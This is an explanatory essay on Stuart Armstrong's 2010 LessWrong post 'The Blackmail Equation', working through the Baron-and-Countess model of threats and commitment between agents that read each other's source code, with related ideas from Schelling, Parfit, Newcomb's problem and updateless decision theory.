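# Stuart Armstrong's "The Blackmail Equation": threats, refusals and counter-commitments between agents that can predict each other

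## The 2010 post and the ideas it assumes

*The Blackmail Equation* is a short essay by Stuart Armstrong on blackmail between two people who can predict each other's choices. He posted it on 10 March 2010 to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and decision-making. In his example, the Countess of Rectitude has had an affair with Baron Chastity, and a blackmailer threatens to reveal it unless she pays him. Armstrong then makes the Baron the blackmailer. Exposure would hurt the Baron as badly as it would hurt her, so it seems that he would never carry out the threat. Armstrong asks what could make the threat work anyway, when both of them reason well and each knows how the other reasons.

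The model comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had recently presented it at a decision theory workshop at the Singularity Institute (SIAI), which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Armstrong describes his version as Yudkowsky's model "filtered through my own understanding" and takes responsibility for any errors. Twelve minutes later he posted a sequel, *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which opens by crediting Yudkowsky with "the whole method for modelling blackmail".

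The retelling may not be entirely faithful. Another workshop participant commented under the first post that Yudkowsky had given only a small presentation, which had left them confused, and that they had tried and failed to get some rough notes on related ideas. Armstrong replied that this commenter might be the wiser of the two, and admitted to "a sloppy understanding of the exact conditions" under which such models apply. Yudkowsky also corrected parts of Armstrong's account in the comments. It seems fair to credit Yudkowsky with the model but to treat the wording as Armstrong's.

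The post contains a payoff table, an informal argument and two short programs but, despite its title, no equation. Armstrong added the programs in an edit after he saw from the comments that readers needed something more exact. He wrote for people who already knew some game theory and had followed a year of argument about decision theory on the forum.

### Payoffs, threats and commitments

A payoff table shows how good each combination of choices is for each player. The numbers cover everything the player cares about, so a Baron who dreads scandal has the scandal in his number already. The most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Armstrong uses in the sequel with these payoffs, the Baron's first:

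| (Baron, Countess) | Countess cooperates | Countess defects |
|---|---|---|
| Baron cooperates | (3, 3) | (0, 5) |
| Baron defects | (5, 0) | (1, 1) |

If the Countess cooperates, the Baron gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If she defects, he gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who reason like this end with 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

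Half a century before Armstrong's post, Ellsberg set out a payoff table for blackmail in a March 1959 lecture, later printed as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). In his game, the victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can accept or punish. Ellsberg noticed that threats are inherently somewhat implausible, because carrying one out usually leaves the threatener worse off. Once the victim has resisted, punishing her gains him nothing. A victim who sees this will resist, and a threatener who knows that she sees it has no reason to threaten her.

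The standard remedy is precommitment, in which the threatener fixes his future conduct in advance, in a way the other player can know and rely on. The classic treatment is Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). One of Schelling's games shows what kind of commitment a threat needs. North is planning a move that East dislikes. East could retaliate, but that would leave both of them worse off, so if North simply moves, East will accept it. To deter North, East has to commit in advance to a conditional choice, retaliating if North moves and holding back if he does not. Committing to a single action would not help. North then has to choose between the status quo and an outcome that is bad for both, and he chooses the status quo. The Baron likewise needs to commit to a rule, which Armstrong calls a tactic, that gives one response if the Countess pays and another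 if she refuses.

A blackmailer makes a promise as well as a threat, since the victim is paying for silence. Schelling describes games in which a player must commit himself to both, because otherwise he would neither carry out the threat nor keep the promise. The Baron needs to commit only to the threat. Exposure would ruin him too, so he has no incentive to expose the Countess once she has paid.

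The Baron's threat does not necessarily fail just because he has as much to lose as his victim. In *National Security Strategy*, a set of course notes on deterrence, Slantchev (2014) argues that, contrary to a common belief, a credible threat need not hurt the opponent more than it hurts the person who makes it. The threatener's own loss matters if it makes him likely to back down. If he truly can no longer back down, the victim can ignore that loss.

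In practice that ability is hard to lose. Schelling observes that after a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo the commitment, and that its credibility beforehand depends on how clearly the victim can see that the threatener has no way to talk himself out of it. He found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves. They stake their reputations, or they break a large threat into a series of small ones so that they can show on the first few that they mean it. Ellsberg's list of techniques includes irrevocable commitment, posting forfeits, and seeming or being irrational. Schelling contrasts this with an imaginary society in which "cross my heart" binds the speaker. In that society, he says, the theory of bargaining would shrink to game strategy and the mechanics of communication.

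Armstrong's characters live in something close to that society. One reader complained in the comments on *The Blackmail Equation* that the central difficulty in game theory is committing credibly to something you would clearly rather not do, and that Armstrong had assumed nearly all of that difficulty away. The complaint is accurate, because the model doesn't explain how a real blackmailer could make himself believed. It examines what happens between players who can already make credible commitments, where the blackmailer's problem is that the victim might be able to commit herself as well.

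Schelling also wrote that in a game where the players want different agreements but would both rather agree than not, "whoever can first commit himself wins", and that if both commit by mistake they are stuck with no agreement. He saw, too, that a victim can gain by losing the power to give in. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a review that was on LessWrong by August 2009, quotes his remark that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim, because a blackmailer gets nothing from someone who cannot afford to pay him. So before Armstrong wrote about the Countess, regular readers of the forum had already met the idea of a victim who binds herself.

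### Newcomb's problem and readable source code

The other half of the background concerns prediction. Most of the argument about it goes back to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Yudkowsky (2010) retells it in *Timeless Decision Theory*. A being with a perfect record of predicting people's choices offers you two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that you would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. It has already made its prediction and left. The argument for taking both boxes is that their contents are now fixed, so you get $1,000 more whatever box B holds. The argument for taking only box B is that everyone who did so has walked away with $1,000,000, while everyone who took both has walked away with $1,000.

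Yudkowsky draws a point about timing from the puzzle that also applies to blackmail. If you could irrevocably resolve to take only box B before the being examines you, all the theories agree that you should, because your resolution would cause the million to be there. They disagree only about what to do if you have made no such resolution and are already standing in front of the boxes. A Countess who has just received a threat is in a similar position. She may well wish she had always been known as someone who never pays, and she has to decide whether that wish gives her any reason to refuse now.

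To make prediction exact, Armstrong makes the Baron and the Countess computer programs that receive each other's source code before deciding. Each program can run the other or reason about its code to work out what it would do in any situation, including situations that never occur. A threat depends on what the Baron would do if the Countess refused. If she pays, nobody ever observes this, and a human victim has to guess it from his character and reputation. A Countess with his code can work it out. However, two programs that each begin by running the other may never stop.

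Readable code also complicates the idea of precommitment. One commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* argued that it makes no sense to speak of precommitting as an event, because your program already settles what you will do and you only have to let the other player know. Others answered that a program can rewrite itself, and that a person may follow a policy at eleven o'clock that he had not yet adopted at ten. The two sides ended up agreeing on more than they first thought, and the dispute hardly matters for the Baron's purposes. He needs his conduct to be settled and visible to the Countess, but it makes no difference to her whether he settled it this morning or was built that way.

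### Causal, timeless and updateless decision theory

Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act whose causal effects are best, given what you now know. The later *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* describes CDT as the dominant view among working decision theorists. A follower of CDT takes both of Newcomb's boxes, because nothing done now can change what is in them. For the same reason, a Baron who follows CDT and has not bound himself keeps quiet after the Countess refuses.

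A CDT agent's promises aren't credible, for the same reason its threats aren't. In a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man is dying of thirst in the desert when a perfectly selfish driver who is very good at reading faces pulls up. The driver offers to take him to town for $100, payable on arrival. If the man follows CDT, he will have no reason to pay once he is safely in town. The driver can see this in his face and leaves him in the desert.

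Timeless decision theory (TDT) is Yudkowsky's alternative. Under TDT, you choose as if you were determining the output of your decision algorithm wherever someone runs or predicts it. The being in Newcomb's problem predicted your choice by working out what your algorithm does, so the output you choose also determines the prediction, and you take only box B. By similar reasoning, two TDT agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if each knows that the other runs the same algorithm, and a TDT hitchhiker gets his ride because he will pay for it.

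In 2009 the theory was still unpublished. Yudkowsky said that explaining it would take a long series of posts, but he published a list of problems it could not solve after someone on the institute's summer programme asked for a research project. One was counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin, tells you that it came up heads, and asks you for $1,000. If the coin had come up tails, the predictor would have given you $1,000,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on heads. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that you should pay, since an agent that expected many such offers would modify itself to pay. His theory did not give that answer, because by the time the agent chooses, it knows that the coin fell heads and that it cannot get the million.

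Updateless decision theory (UDT) does provide it. Wei Dai first set out UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which he wrote because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon. Under UDT, you follow the policy that looked best before you had observed anything. In Dai's formulation, a program that receives an input works out which output would be best across all the possible worlds it cares about, including those the input seems to exclude.

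Dai works through a version of the coin case with smaller stakes. The agent starts with $100, the predictor asks for $100 on heads, and the prize on tails is $10,000. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that pays ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends with $100 either way. An agent using UDT pays, even after seeing the coin land heads. In the blackmail case, the Countess is the agent and the threat she receives plays the role of the coin. Under CDT, she chooses her response given that the threat has arrived, whereas under UDT she follows the policy towards threats that would have been best before one arrived.

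### What was still unsolved

The other two items on the 2009 list both involved several agents. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested the first, in which ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four outsiders half the pie to share, keeping a quarter each for themselves, so everyone in the new majority gains. But four people now have nothing and four have only an eighth each, so they have reason to make another deal. Whatever split a majority agrees on, another majority can form that prefers a different one, and Yudkowsky had no theory of what ideal agents would do.

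The last item is the closest to blackmail. Yudkowsky argues that the usual account of why two timeless agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma leaves out a step. Neither should cooperate merely because it predicts the other will. Against a partner who cooperates no matter what, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. An agent should cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on its own. The other agent reasons the same way, so each choice depends on how the other choice depends on it, and the chain of conditions has no end.

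In the prisoner's dilemma, symmetry stops the regress. The two agents face the same problem with the same algorithm, so each can expect the other to make the same choice, and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Yudkowsky then asked about the general case, with many agents who have different options and who all want their decisions to depend on how the others' decisions depend on theirs. He wrote that his theory worked only where he could treat the other agent's decision as a function of his own choice alone. Newcomb's problem has that form by stipulation, and the prisoner's dilemma has it because of the symmetry. Outside such cases, he did not know how to stop the regress.

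He did not mention blackmail there, and Armstrong does not cite the list. But a blackmailer and his victim are not in symmetrical positions, and if both can read source code, they face the same regress, because the Baron's best tactic depends on how the Countess would respond to it, and her best response depends on what she expects of him. The workshop model avoids this regress by giving the players unequal powers. The Baron works out how she would respond to each tactic before choosing one. The Countess treats his chosen tactic as fixed and decides only whether to pay. Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a superior epistemic vantage.

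## How the Baron's threat succeeds

In Armstrong's example, exposure costs the Baron and the Countess 100 each, and a payment moves 10 from her to him. If she keeps her money and he keeps quiet, both stay at zero. *The Blackmail Equation* puts the numbers in a table:

| (Baron, Countess) | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals | (-90, -110) | (-100, -100) |
| Baron stays silent | (10, -10) | (0, 0) |

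Whatever the Countess does, the Baron is 100 better off if he then stays silent, so to get the 10 he has to settle in advance how he will respond to each of her choices.

### The four tactics

The Baron has two possible responses to each of the Countess's two choices, which gives him four tactics. For each tactic, he assumes that she knows he has adopted it and does whatever is then best for her.

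| Tactic | If she pays | If she does not | Her payoff from paying | Her payoff from not paying | Result (Baron, Countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | reveal | silent | -110 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Blabbermouth | reveal | reveal | -110 | -100 | (-100, -100) |
| Not-a-word | silent | silent | -10 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Blackmail | silent | reveal | -10 | -100 | (10, -10) |

Only the blackmail tactic makes paying the better choice for her, so it is the only one that earns the Baron 10. Under not-a-word he keeps quiet whether or not she pays, and under blabbermouth he reveals the affair either way, so in both cases paying would only leave her 10 worse off. The sum is arbitrary. Exposure would leave her 100 worse off, so by the same reasoning she would pay any demand below that.

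The Baron's own loss from exposure doesn't affect his choice to blackmail the Countess, because when he does, she pays and he stays silent. In Armstrong's exaggerated example, the Baron could threaten to reveal the affair and then sell his children into slavery, kill his dogs and burn his palace, and it would make no difference as long as he could still commit himself to doing it. As Slantchev observes, a threat harms the person who makes it only if it fails.

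The Baron must be confident that she will pay. If she refuses with probability *p*, blackmail is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* to him, which beats the 0 he gets from not-a-word only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. If carrying out the threat lost him 1,000 instead of 100, *p* would have to be below 1%. So a Baron who might be wrong about her has good reason not to threaten to burn his own palace as well, since burning it would hurt him without giving her any further reason to pay.

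### What the Baron needs

Armstrong lists four conditions for the threat to work. The first two both require the Baron to decide after the Countess, one so that she cannot react to his decision and the other so that he can react to hers. The other two are that he can precommit to a particular tactic and that she finds the precommitment plausible.

The Baron settles his tactic before she chooses, and she knows what it is. He reveals the affair or stays silent after she chooses. If he acted before then, her choice could no longer affect whether he revealed the affair. If he settled his tactic after she chose, he would have had nothing to threaten her with.

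Moving second would not help the Baron without his commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a version of the game in which the second player has the same four patterns of response as the Baron: cooperate regardless, defect regardless, imitate the first player or do the opposite. Hume described such a case with two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. The first would like help now and could return it tomorrow, but his neighbour expects him not to bother and stays at home, so both lose their harvests. Although the first farmer moves second, he gains nothing from it because he cannot commit to returning the help.

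For two programs, Armstrong restates the requirements as six conditions:

1. The Baron and the Countess exchange source code.
2. Both are rational.
3. The Countess can only pay or not pay.
4. The Baron chooses among tactics that depend on what she does.
5. The Baron models her as treating his decision as a fixed fact that she cannot influence.
6. She does treat it that way.

The last two are separate because the Baron's model of her could be wrong. Armstrong first argued in places that a rational agent's beliefs must be true, but removed those lines for what he called "Godelian reasons". A sufficiently strong consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so rationality alone does not guarantee that the Baron models her correctly.

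Game theorists call this arrangement an inverse Stackelberg game, in which a leader announces a rule for responding to a follower's action. In an ordinary Stackelberg game, the leader announces an action and the follower responds to it. That wouldn't help the Baron, who could get 0 by announcing silence or −100 by announcing exposure. In *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers*, Averboukh (2014) proves that the leader in an inverse game can obtain any outcome that gives the follower at least as much as she could guarantee herself whatever he did. His rule is to play his part in that outcome if she plays hers, and otherwise to respond in the way that hurts her most.

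The blackmail tactic is an instance of that rule. The Baron can reduce the Countess's payoff to −110 if she pays and to −100 if she does not, so the most she can guarantee herself is −100. Paying for his silence leaves her with −10, well above that, so the Baron can get the outcome he likes best.

### Superior epistemic vantage

The Baron's superior epistemic vantage lets him choose a conditional tactic that the Countess then takes as given. One commenter objected that this advantage is instrumental, not epistemic. That seems right, since each has the other's code, and her knowledge of his tactic even works against her. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and then makes the best reply to what the simulation shows. If the cost of simulation is negative, the simulating player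 always simulates, which gives the simulated player the power to commit first.

The same thing happens with Armstrong's numbers. If the Countess had to choose without knowing the Baron's tactic, two outcomes would be stable, meaning that neither player could gain by changing alone. She could pay while he followed blackmail, or refuse while he followed not-a-word. The second would be stable because switching to blackmail without her knowledge would bring him −100. Once she always reads his tactic and makes the best reply, the second outcome is no longer stable, because he can switch to blackmail and rely on her to notice and pay.

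Two players cannot both be in this position toward each other. Each would have to be right that the other treats his or her tactic as fixed, even though both are adjusting their tactics to each other's. In a simple example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one player's rule is to do the same as the other, and the other's rule is to do the opposite, so no pair of moves satisfies both. Nigel Howard, who was probably the first to study such rules systematically, avoided this problem by ranking them. At the lowest level, both players choose plain moves. One level up, one player chooses a rule for responding to the other's moves, and a level above that, the other can choose a rule for responding to those rules. In this scheme the Baron is one level above the Countess.

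Armstrong concedes in a footnote that his argument "is a lie", because the true version would be tedious. The Countess may speculate about what else the Baron might do and may have a dozen other options, provided they both know that none of this will affect her choice. Her weaker position therefore comes from how she decides. Yudkowsky made a similar correction in the comments, saying that the Baron cannot always obtain the vantage but wins if he happens to have it over a Countess of the right design.

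The Baron's advantage doesn't come from the payoffs, since exposure hurts him and the Countess equally. A commenter pointed out that after paying, the Countess could use the same secret to blackmail the Baron for her money back, and he could then blackmail her again. The model rules this out only by letting the Baron, but not the Countess, use conditional tactics.

Armstrong compares the Baron to Omega, the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Omega's tactic is to provide a million if you take one box and nothing if you take both. You cannot respond with a rule of your own, such as taking both boxes if Omega follows that tactic and one if it does not. Like the Countess, you take the tactic as given and choose. Omega acts first, filling the box based on a prediction, whereas the Baron can wait to see whether the Countess pays. Omega's tactic also leaves you a million richer, so a player in this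 position can make an offer as well as a threat.

### The Archduke

The Countess has a brother, the Archduke of Respectability, who can threaten the Baron on her behalf if he has the vantage over the Baron. He announces that he will shoot the Baron if the Baron adopts blackmail or blabbermouth, but that he has no objection to anti-blackmail or not-a-word. Both permitted tactics give the Baron 0, which he presumably prefers to being shot, and the Countess keeps her 10. In Howard's ranking, the Archduke is one level above the Baron because he has a rule for responding to the Baron's rules.

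A commenter argued that the Archduke needs no such advantage, because he could make exposure unacceptable to the Baron and let both the Baron and the Countess know it. The Countess would then refuse to pay, knowing that the Baron would never reveal the affair. This fails if the Baron can commit himself as firmly as the model assumes. Being shot for revealing the affair is then, like losing his palace, a terrible consequence of an act he does not expect to perform, so the Countess still pays. Armstrong's Archduke succeeds because he punishes the choice of tactic, which the Baron actually has to make.

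A penalty for paying blackmail would also protect the Countess, as in Schelling's remark about severe and certain penalties. With Armstrong's numbers, any penalty above 90 would make paying worse for her than exposure. She would then refuse to pay, and since blackmail would give the Baron a payoff of −100, he would leave her alone.

### The two programs

Armstrong's two short programs show how the calculation can finish. The Baron's is Baron(S_C), where S_C is the Countess's source code. Hers is Countess(X, S_B), where S_B is his source code and X is a fact about the world, which may or may not settle what his tactic is. Suppose that she starts with an X that leaves it open:

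1. Countess(X, S_B) cannot find his tactic in X, so it runs Baron(S_C).
2. Baron(S_C) checks from her code that she would accept his tactic as a fixed fact. It then tries the four tactics in turn.
3. It calls Countess(anti-blackmail, S_B). This input does settle his tactic, so her program has no need to run his. It compares −110 with 0 and returns "not pay", which is worth 0 to him.
4. It calls her program with blabbermouth and then with not-a-word. Both calls return "not pay", worth −100 and 0 to him.
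5. It calls Countess(blackmail, S_B), which compares −10 with −100 and returns "pay", worth 10 to him.
6. Baron(S_C) selects blackmail. The original Countess program stops running it, accepts blackmail as a fixed fact, and pays.

The calls stop after three levels because her program runs his only when her input doesn't specify his tactic, and his program always specifies one when it calls hers.

Her program also stops running his as soon as it finds the tactic, so the Baron can check his prediction. After choosing, he can run her program without supplying a tactic. It will run his program only until he chooses, so it never reaches the check that would start another round.

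Armstrong says that the programs predict each other correctly in this situation but are incomplete, would not do well against agents in general, and might fall into infinite loops. The Baron's program only has instructions for a Countess who accepts his tactic as fixed, and Armstrong does not explain how it would tell from her code whether she does. Her program would loop forever against a Baron who began by running it without supplying a tactic, because it would run his program, which would run hers again. The philosopher Peter Danielson also treated players in the prisoner's dilemma as programs that could read and run each other, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some pairs of these programs loop endlessly.

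The programs also show that the Baron's power comes from the Countess's code, which Armstrong wrote so that she accepts the Baron's tactic as fixed. Nothing the Baron computes causes her to accept it.

### The nuclear prisoner's dilemma

In the sequel, *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the Baron and the Countess play an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The Baron keeps his advantage and again has four tactics. If he always cooperates (the "trusting soul") or does the opposite of what she does (the "contrarian"), she defects and he gets 0. If he always defects (the "bastard"), she defects too and they get 1 each. If he copies her (the "copycat"), she gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates and they get 3 each. This is the best he can do, and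 both do better than the 1 each they would get under standard game theory.

The butler has left a pair of nuclear bombs by the bed. Each player now has a third option, setting off a bomb, which gives both players −∞. The Baron adopts a tactic Armstrong calls nuclear blackmail. He defects if the Countess cooperates and sets off his bomb if she does anything else. Cooperating gives her 0 and every alternative gives her −∞, so she cooperates and the result is (5, 0).

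The Baron has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 tactics in this game, because a tactic specifies one of three responses to each of three moves. Armstrong says there are nine, which is the number of cells in the payoff table. The error does not affect the result, because 5 is the highest payoff in the table and no overlooked tactic could earn the Baron more.

Averboukh's theorem explains why the bombs help the Baron. In the ordinary dilemma, the Countess can guarantee herself 1 by defecting, so the Baron can reach only outcomes that give her at least 1, and the best of these for him is (3, 3). With the bombs, he can impose −∞ on her whatever she does, so she can no longer guarantee herself anything, and he can reach even an outcome that gives her 0.

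Because the loss is infinite, however, any chance that the Countess will refuse makes the Baron's expected payoff −∞. The reader who complained that Armstrong had assumed away the difficulty of committing thought the problem was even worse in the sequel. The threat can also work with a finite loss. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes a later passage in which Yudkowsky describes the game with −100 for each player. The Countess still prefers 0 to −100, but the Baron does better with nuclear blackmail than with copycat only if the chance that she refuses is below about 2%. He presents the threat there as working on "a naive counterparty".

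## Refusing to pay, and telling threats from offers

The first question in the comments on *The Blackmail Equation* is what stops the Countess from having already committed herself never to respond to blackmail. Nothing in the payoffs does. Her program would need only one line, which returns "not pay" whatever tactic the Baron has chosen. His four tactics then give these results:

| Tactic | What he does when she refuses | Result (Baron, Countess) |
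|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | silent | (0, 0) |
| Blabbermouth | reveal | (-100, -100) |
| Not-a-word | silent | (0, 0) |
| Blackmail | reveal | (-100, -100) |

A Baron who has read the Countess's code chooses one of the two tactics worth 0 to him, and he keeps quiet under both. The Countess ends with 0, which is 10 better than in Armstrong's model. If he did threaten her, she would lose 100, where Armstrong's Countess loses 10. She does better because the Baron acts on his predictions, and a Baron who made threats regardless of his predictions would ruin them both.

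Armstrong's Countess loses her 10 because she adjusts to the Baron's tactic, whereas the refuser ignores it. The refuser's program also always finishes, because it never runs the Baron's program.

### Yudkowsky's corrections

In the first version of his post, Armstrong ruled out such a Countess. He asked whether she could raise herself to the superior vantage and escape the Baron, and answered "Alas no". He argued that once her tactics depended on his, each would model the other in an endless loop.

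Yudkowsky replied that the workshop had not reached that conclusion and had shown only that "a Countess designed a particular way can be blackmailed". Nobody had said that she could not raise herself to a better position. He added that she could also decide not to pay, "unconditional on anything the Baron does", and that it would not really be her problem if the Baron's program then ran forever. He thought the most likely resolution was the one he had also given at the workshop, "respond to offers, not to threats".

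Armstrong said that he had understood the points but had oversimplified them. He kept a narrower claim, that a Countess who treats the Baron's tactic as fixed cannot decide to stop doing so, because if she could stop, she was never really treating it as fixed. That seems right, but it describes an existing program and is no argument against writing a different one. He also edited the post to say that the argument about infinite loops held only for "certain naive algorithms", and replaced it with the claim that the two players cannot each have the vantage over the other.

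Another commenter concluded that the Baron can blackmail the Countess only if her decision algorithm is defective. Armstrong answered that nobody yet had an algorithm that reliably responded to offers and not to threats, so every algorithm anyone could design at the time would count as defective. The commenter thought the rule itself would serve as an algorithm among rational agents who know all about each other, because following it works best, but could not say how to extend it to uncertain agents.

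Armstrong's reply is fair, but it doesn't address the one-line program that always refuses, which anyone can write. That program does so well because the only choice in the model is whether to pay the Baron. An agent that also had to buy food would starve if it ran a program that never paid anyone. The hard part is writing a program that refuses blackmail but still makes ordinary purchases.

### Parfit's threat-ignorers

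One commenter pointed out that the philosopher Parfit (1984) had already discussed this topic in *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit imagines people who are transparent, meaning they cannot deceive one another, and who never knowingly do what will be worse for themselves. He asks which of them would gain by changing.

Parfit separates threats from warnings. If I say I will do X unless you do Y, that is a warning if X would be worse for you but not for me, and a threat if X would be worse for both of us. The Baron makes a threat, because exposure would ruin him too. The stranger at the start of Armstrong's post presumably has nothing to lose, so he gives a warning.

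A threat-fulfiller never does what he believes will be worse for him, except that he always carries out his threats. Among transparent people, he can demand the largest share of any joint project, and with a terrible enough weapon he can make the others his slaves. Parfit's answer is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in to a threat, even if he can see that he will suffer for it. Threat-fulfillers gain nothing by threatening a person they can see is like this.

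Parfit tests the idea with two people who share a desert island. One of them becomes a threat-fulfiller and forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. The slave then makes himself a transparent threat-ignorer, which ends his slavery. One day the former master forgets this and repeats his old threat to get a coconut. The other man refuses, knowing what will follow, and the bomb kills them both.

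Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to turn himself into a threat-ignorer, because this was almost certain to benefit him greatly and the risk was small. But he thinks refusing to hand over the coconut was irrational, because it was disastrous for the slave and better for no one. The commenter who recommended the passage reported that Parfit "comes out in favor of threat-ignoring", but Parfit favours only acquiring the disposition and denies that this makes the act rational.

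Others in the thread disagreed with him about the act. One advised that whenever you wish you had bound yourself earlier to do something now, you should just do it. The Baron will find that policy in your code, so he won't bother to commit himself.

The Baron doesn't care who is right, since he only needs to know whether the Countess will refuse. It matters more to her, because if she shares Parfit's view of the act and behaves accordingly, she will pay once threatened, and the Baron will foresee this and threaten her. Parfit accepts that among transparent people "it might be rational to deceive ourselves about rationality".

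Armstrong also points out that ignoring threats only avoids losses, whereas being trusted to keep promises lets a person make agreements that leave everyone better off. In his table, the Countess can do no better than 0 by refusing.

Outside the model, the Countess would also have to make the Baron believe her. The complaint that Armstrong assumed away the difficulty of credible commitment applies to her refusal as much as to the Baron's threat. Schelling advised establishing a commitment in small steps, but Parfit doubts that this proves much. Someone who only wanted to look like a threat-ignorer would also ignore a threat when the harm from doing so was small, so a Countess who has refused a few petty demands has not shown that she would accept ruin.

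### Refusing some of the time

Outright refusal can lead to large losses when it fails to deter. Much later, in a debate about commitment races, Yudkowsky described a way to refuse that loses less. His example is the ultimatum game, in which two players divide $10 if they agree on a split and get nothing if they don't. If Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair and the other player demands $6, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns the other player slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, which is no better than asking for the fair share. Yudkowsky still gets $4 most of the time, or about $3.33 on average, whereas a flat refusal would leave him with nothing. Similarly, he would agree to a demand for $9 with a probability just under 5/9.

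The Countess can do something similar. The Baron loses on average by blackmailing her if she refuses with a probability above 1/11, so she can pay nine times out of ten and still make blackmail unprofitable.

A Countess who pays just under 10/11 of the time loses about 18.2 on average when she is threatened, compared with 10 if she always paid and 100 if she always refused. But every Baron will threaten a Countess who always pays, while she will be threatened only by Barons who make threats regardless of the Countess's policy. She does better than the Countess who always pays as long as such Barons make up less than 55% of the total. For a Countess who always refuses, the limit is 10%.

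How often she can afford to pay depends on what exposure would cost the blackmailer. If it would cost him *c*, she has to pay with a probability below *c*/(*c* + 10):

| Blackmailer's loss from exposure | Highest probability of paying that still deters him | Her average loss if he threatens anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | just under 91% | 18.2 |
| 10 | just under 50% | 55 |
| 1 | just under 9% | 91.8 |
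| 0 | none | 100 |

The Baron's own loss from carrying out his threat made no difference in Armstrong's model. But once the Countess refuses some of the time, that loss helps deter him, and the larger it is, the more often she can give in without making blackmail worthwhile.

The last row covers the stranger, who has reason to threaten the Countess if there is any chance she will pay, and who loses nothing even if she is certain to refuse. One reader of Armstrong's later posts on blackmail imagined a worse case, in which a newspaper has offered the Baron $100,000 for the letters and he offers them to the Countess for $50,000. If she refuses, he sells them to the newspaper for more. The reader advised committing to refuse a blackmailer who would have to pay to publish, but not this Baron.

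The Countess also needs a random draw that the Baron cannot predict. If he could run her program and see the result in advance, he would threaten her only when she was going to pay. She has to draw only once and keep to the result. If she drew again whenever he repeated the demand, asking twice would raise his chance of payment above 99%.

The calculation also assumes that she knows what the Baron would have got without the threat. In the ultimatum game, Yudkowsky compares the demand with a fair share of $5. Here she compares it with 0, the Baron's payoff when he says nothing and she keeps her money. Armstrong's table gives that number, but in most dealings between people, somebody has to decide what it is.

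### What counts as a threat

Suppose the Countess has an illness that will leave her 100 worse off, and a physician offers to cure it for 10. She must choose between −10 and −100, exactly as she does when the Baron threatens her. If she decides using only those two numbers, she will either pay both the Baron and the physician or refuse both.

Vladimir Nesov raised this problem in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010). The natural way to tell the cases apart is to compare them with a default, what happens if the other person does nothing. A blackmailer leaves you with two options that are both worse than the default, one of which benefits him. In a trade, the default is worse for you than the options on offer. The Countess's payoff would have been 0 without the Baron's threat and −100 without the physician.

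But Nesov objects that the threat or offer has already been made by the time she decides, so the default is no longer possible, and he asks why an impossible outcome should affect her choice. Without the default for comparison, abstaining from harm looks the same as doing good, and the Baron's restraint could count as "a charitable gift of not blowing up your car". Nesov suspects that "blackmail" is only a name for the feeling people have when a mental process they do not understand inclines them not to cooperate. If so, people would have to rely almost entirely on intuition to apply the rule "don't respond to blackmail".

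One commenter answered that the blackmailer could have stayed silent, and would have if his victim had convincingly committed to refusing. Nesov asked why that outcome is more relevant than one in which the Flying Spaghetti Monster hands out $1,000. The commenter replied that the victim could have brought about the blackmailer's silence by committing differently, but no commitment could bring about the Monster's gift. This seems to me the best answer in the thread, because it makes the default depend on something the Countess controls. Being known to refuse the Baron improves someone's result from −10 to 0, while being known to refuse physicians worsens it from −10 to −100. The same commenter described the difference as wanting a threatener to pick someone else but a trader to pick you.

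Another proposal was to ask what the other person would do if he thought you could not respond to incentives. By this test, a man who asks $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond is a blackmailer if he would otherwise have saved the child for free. If he doesn't care about children, he is only offering a service. The commenter who proposed the test saw that it gives people a reason to become cruel, so that their threats will count as offers. Nesov added that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" does not describe any particular agent.

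Armstrong attempted a definition in 2013, in a comic story about the same two characters, which LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion* page lists as *Countess and Baron attempt to define blackmail, fail*. It begins with a case that seems clear. The Baron gives his acolyte a pile of embarrassing letters, with orders to publish them unless the Countess hands over a priceless vase. Publishing would be bad for the Baron in itself, so the plan makes sense only as a way to force her to do something that benefits him, and she would much prefer him to be unable to do it. (A servant breaks the vase, so she has nothing to hand over, and the acolyte publishes the letters as instructed.)

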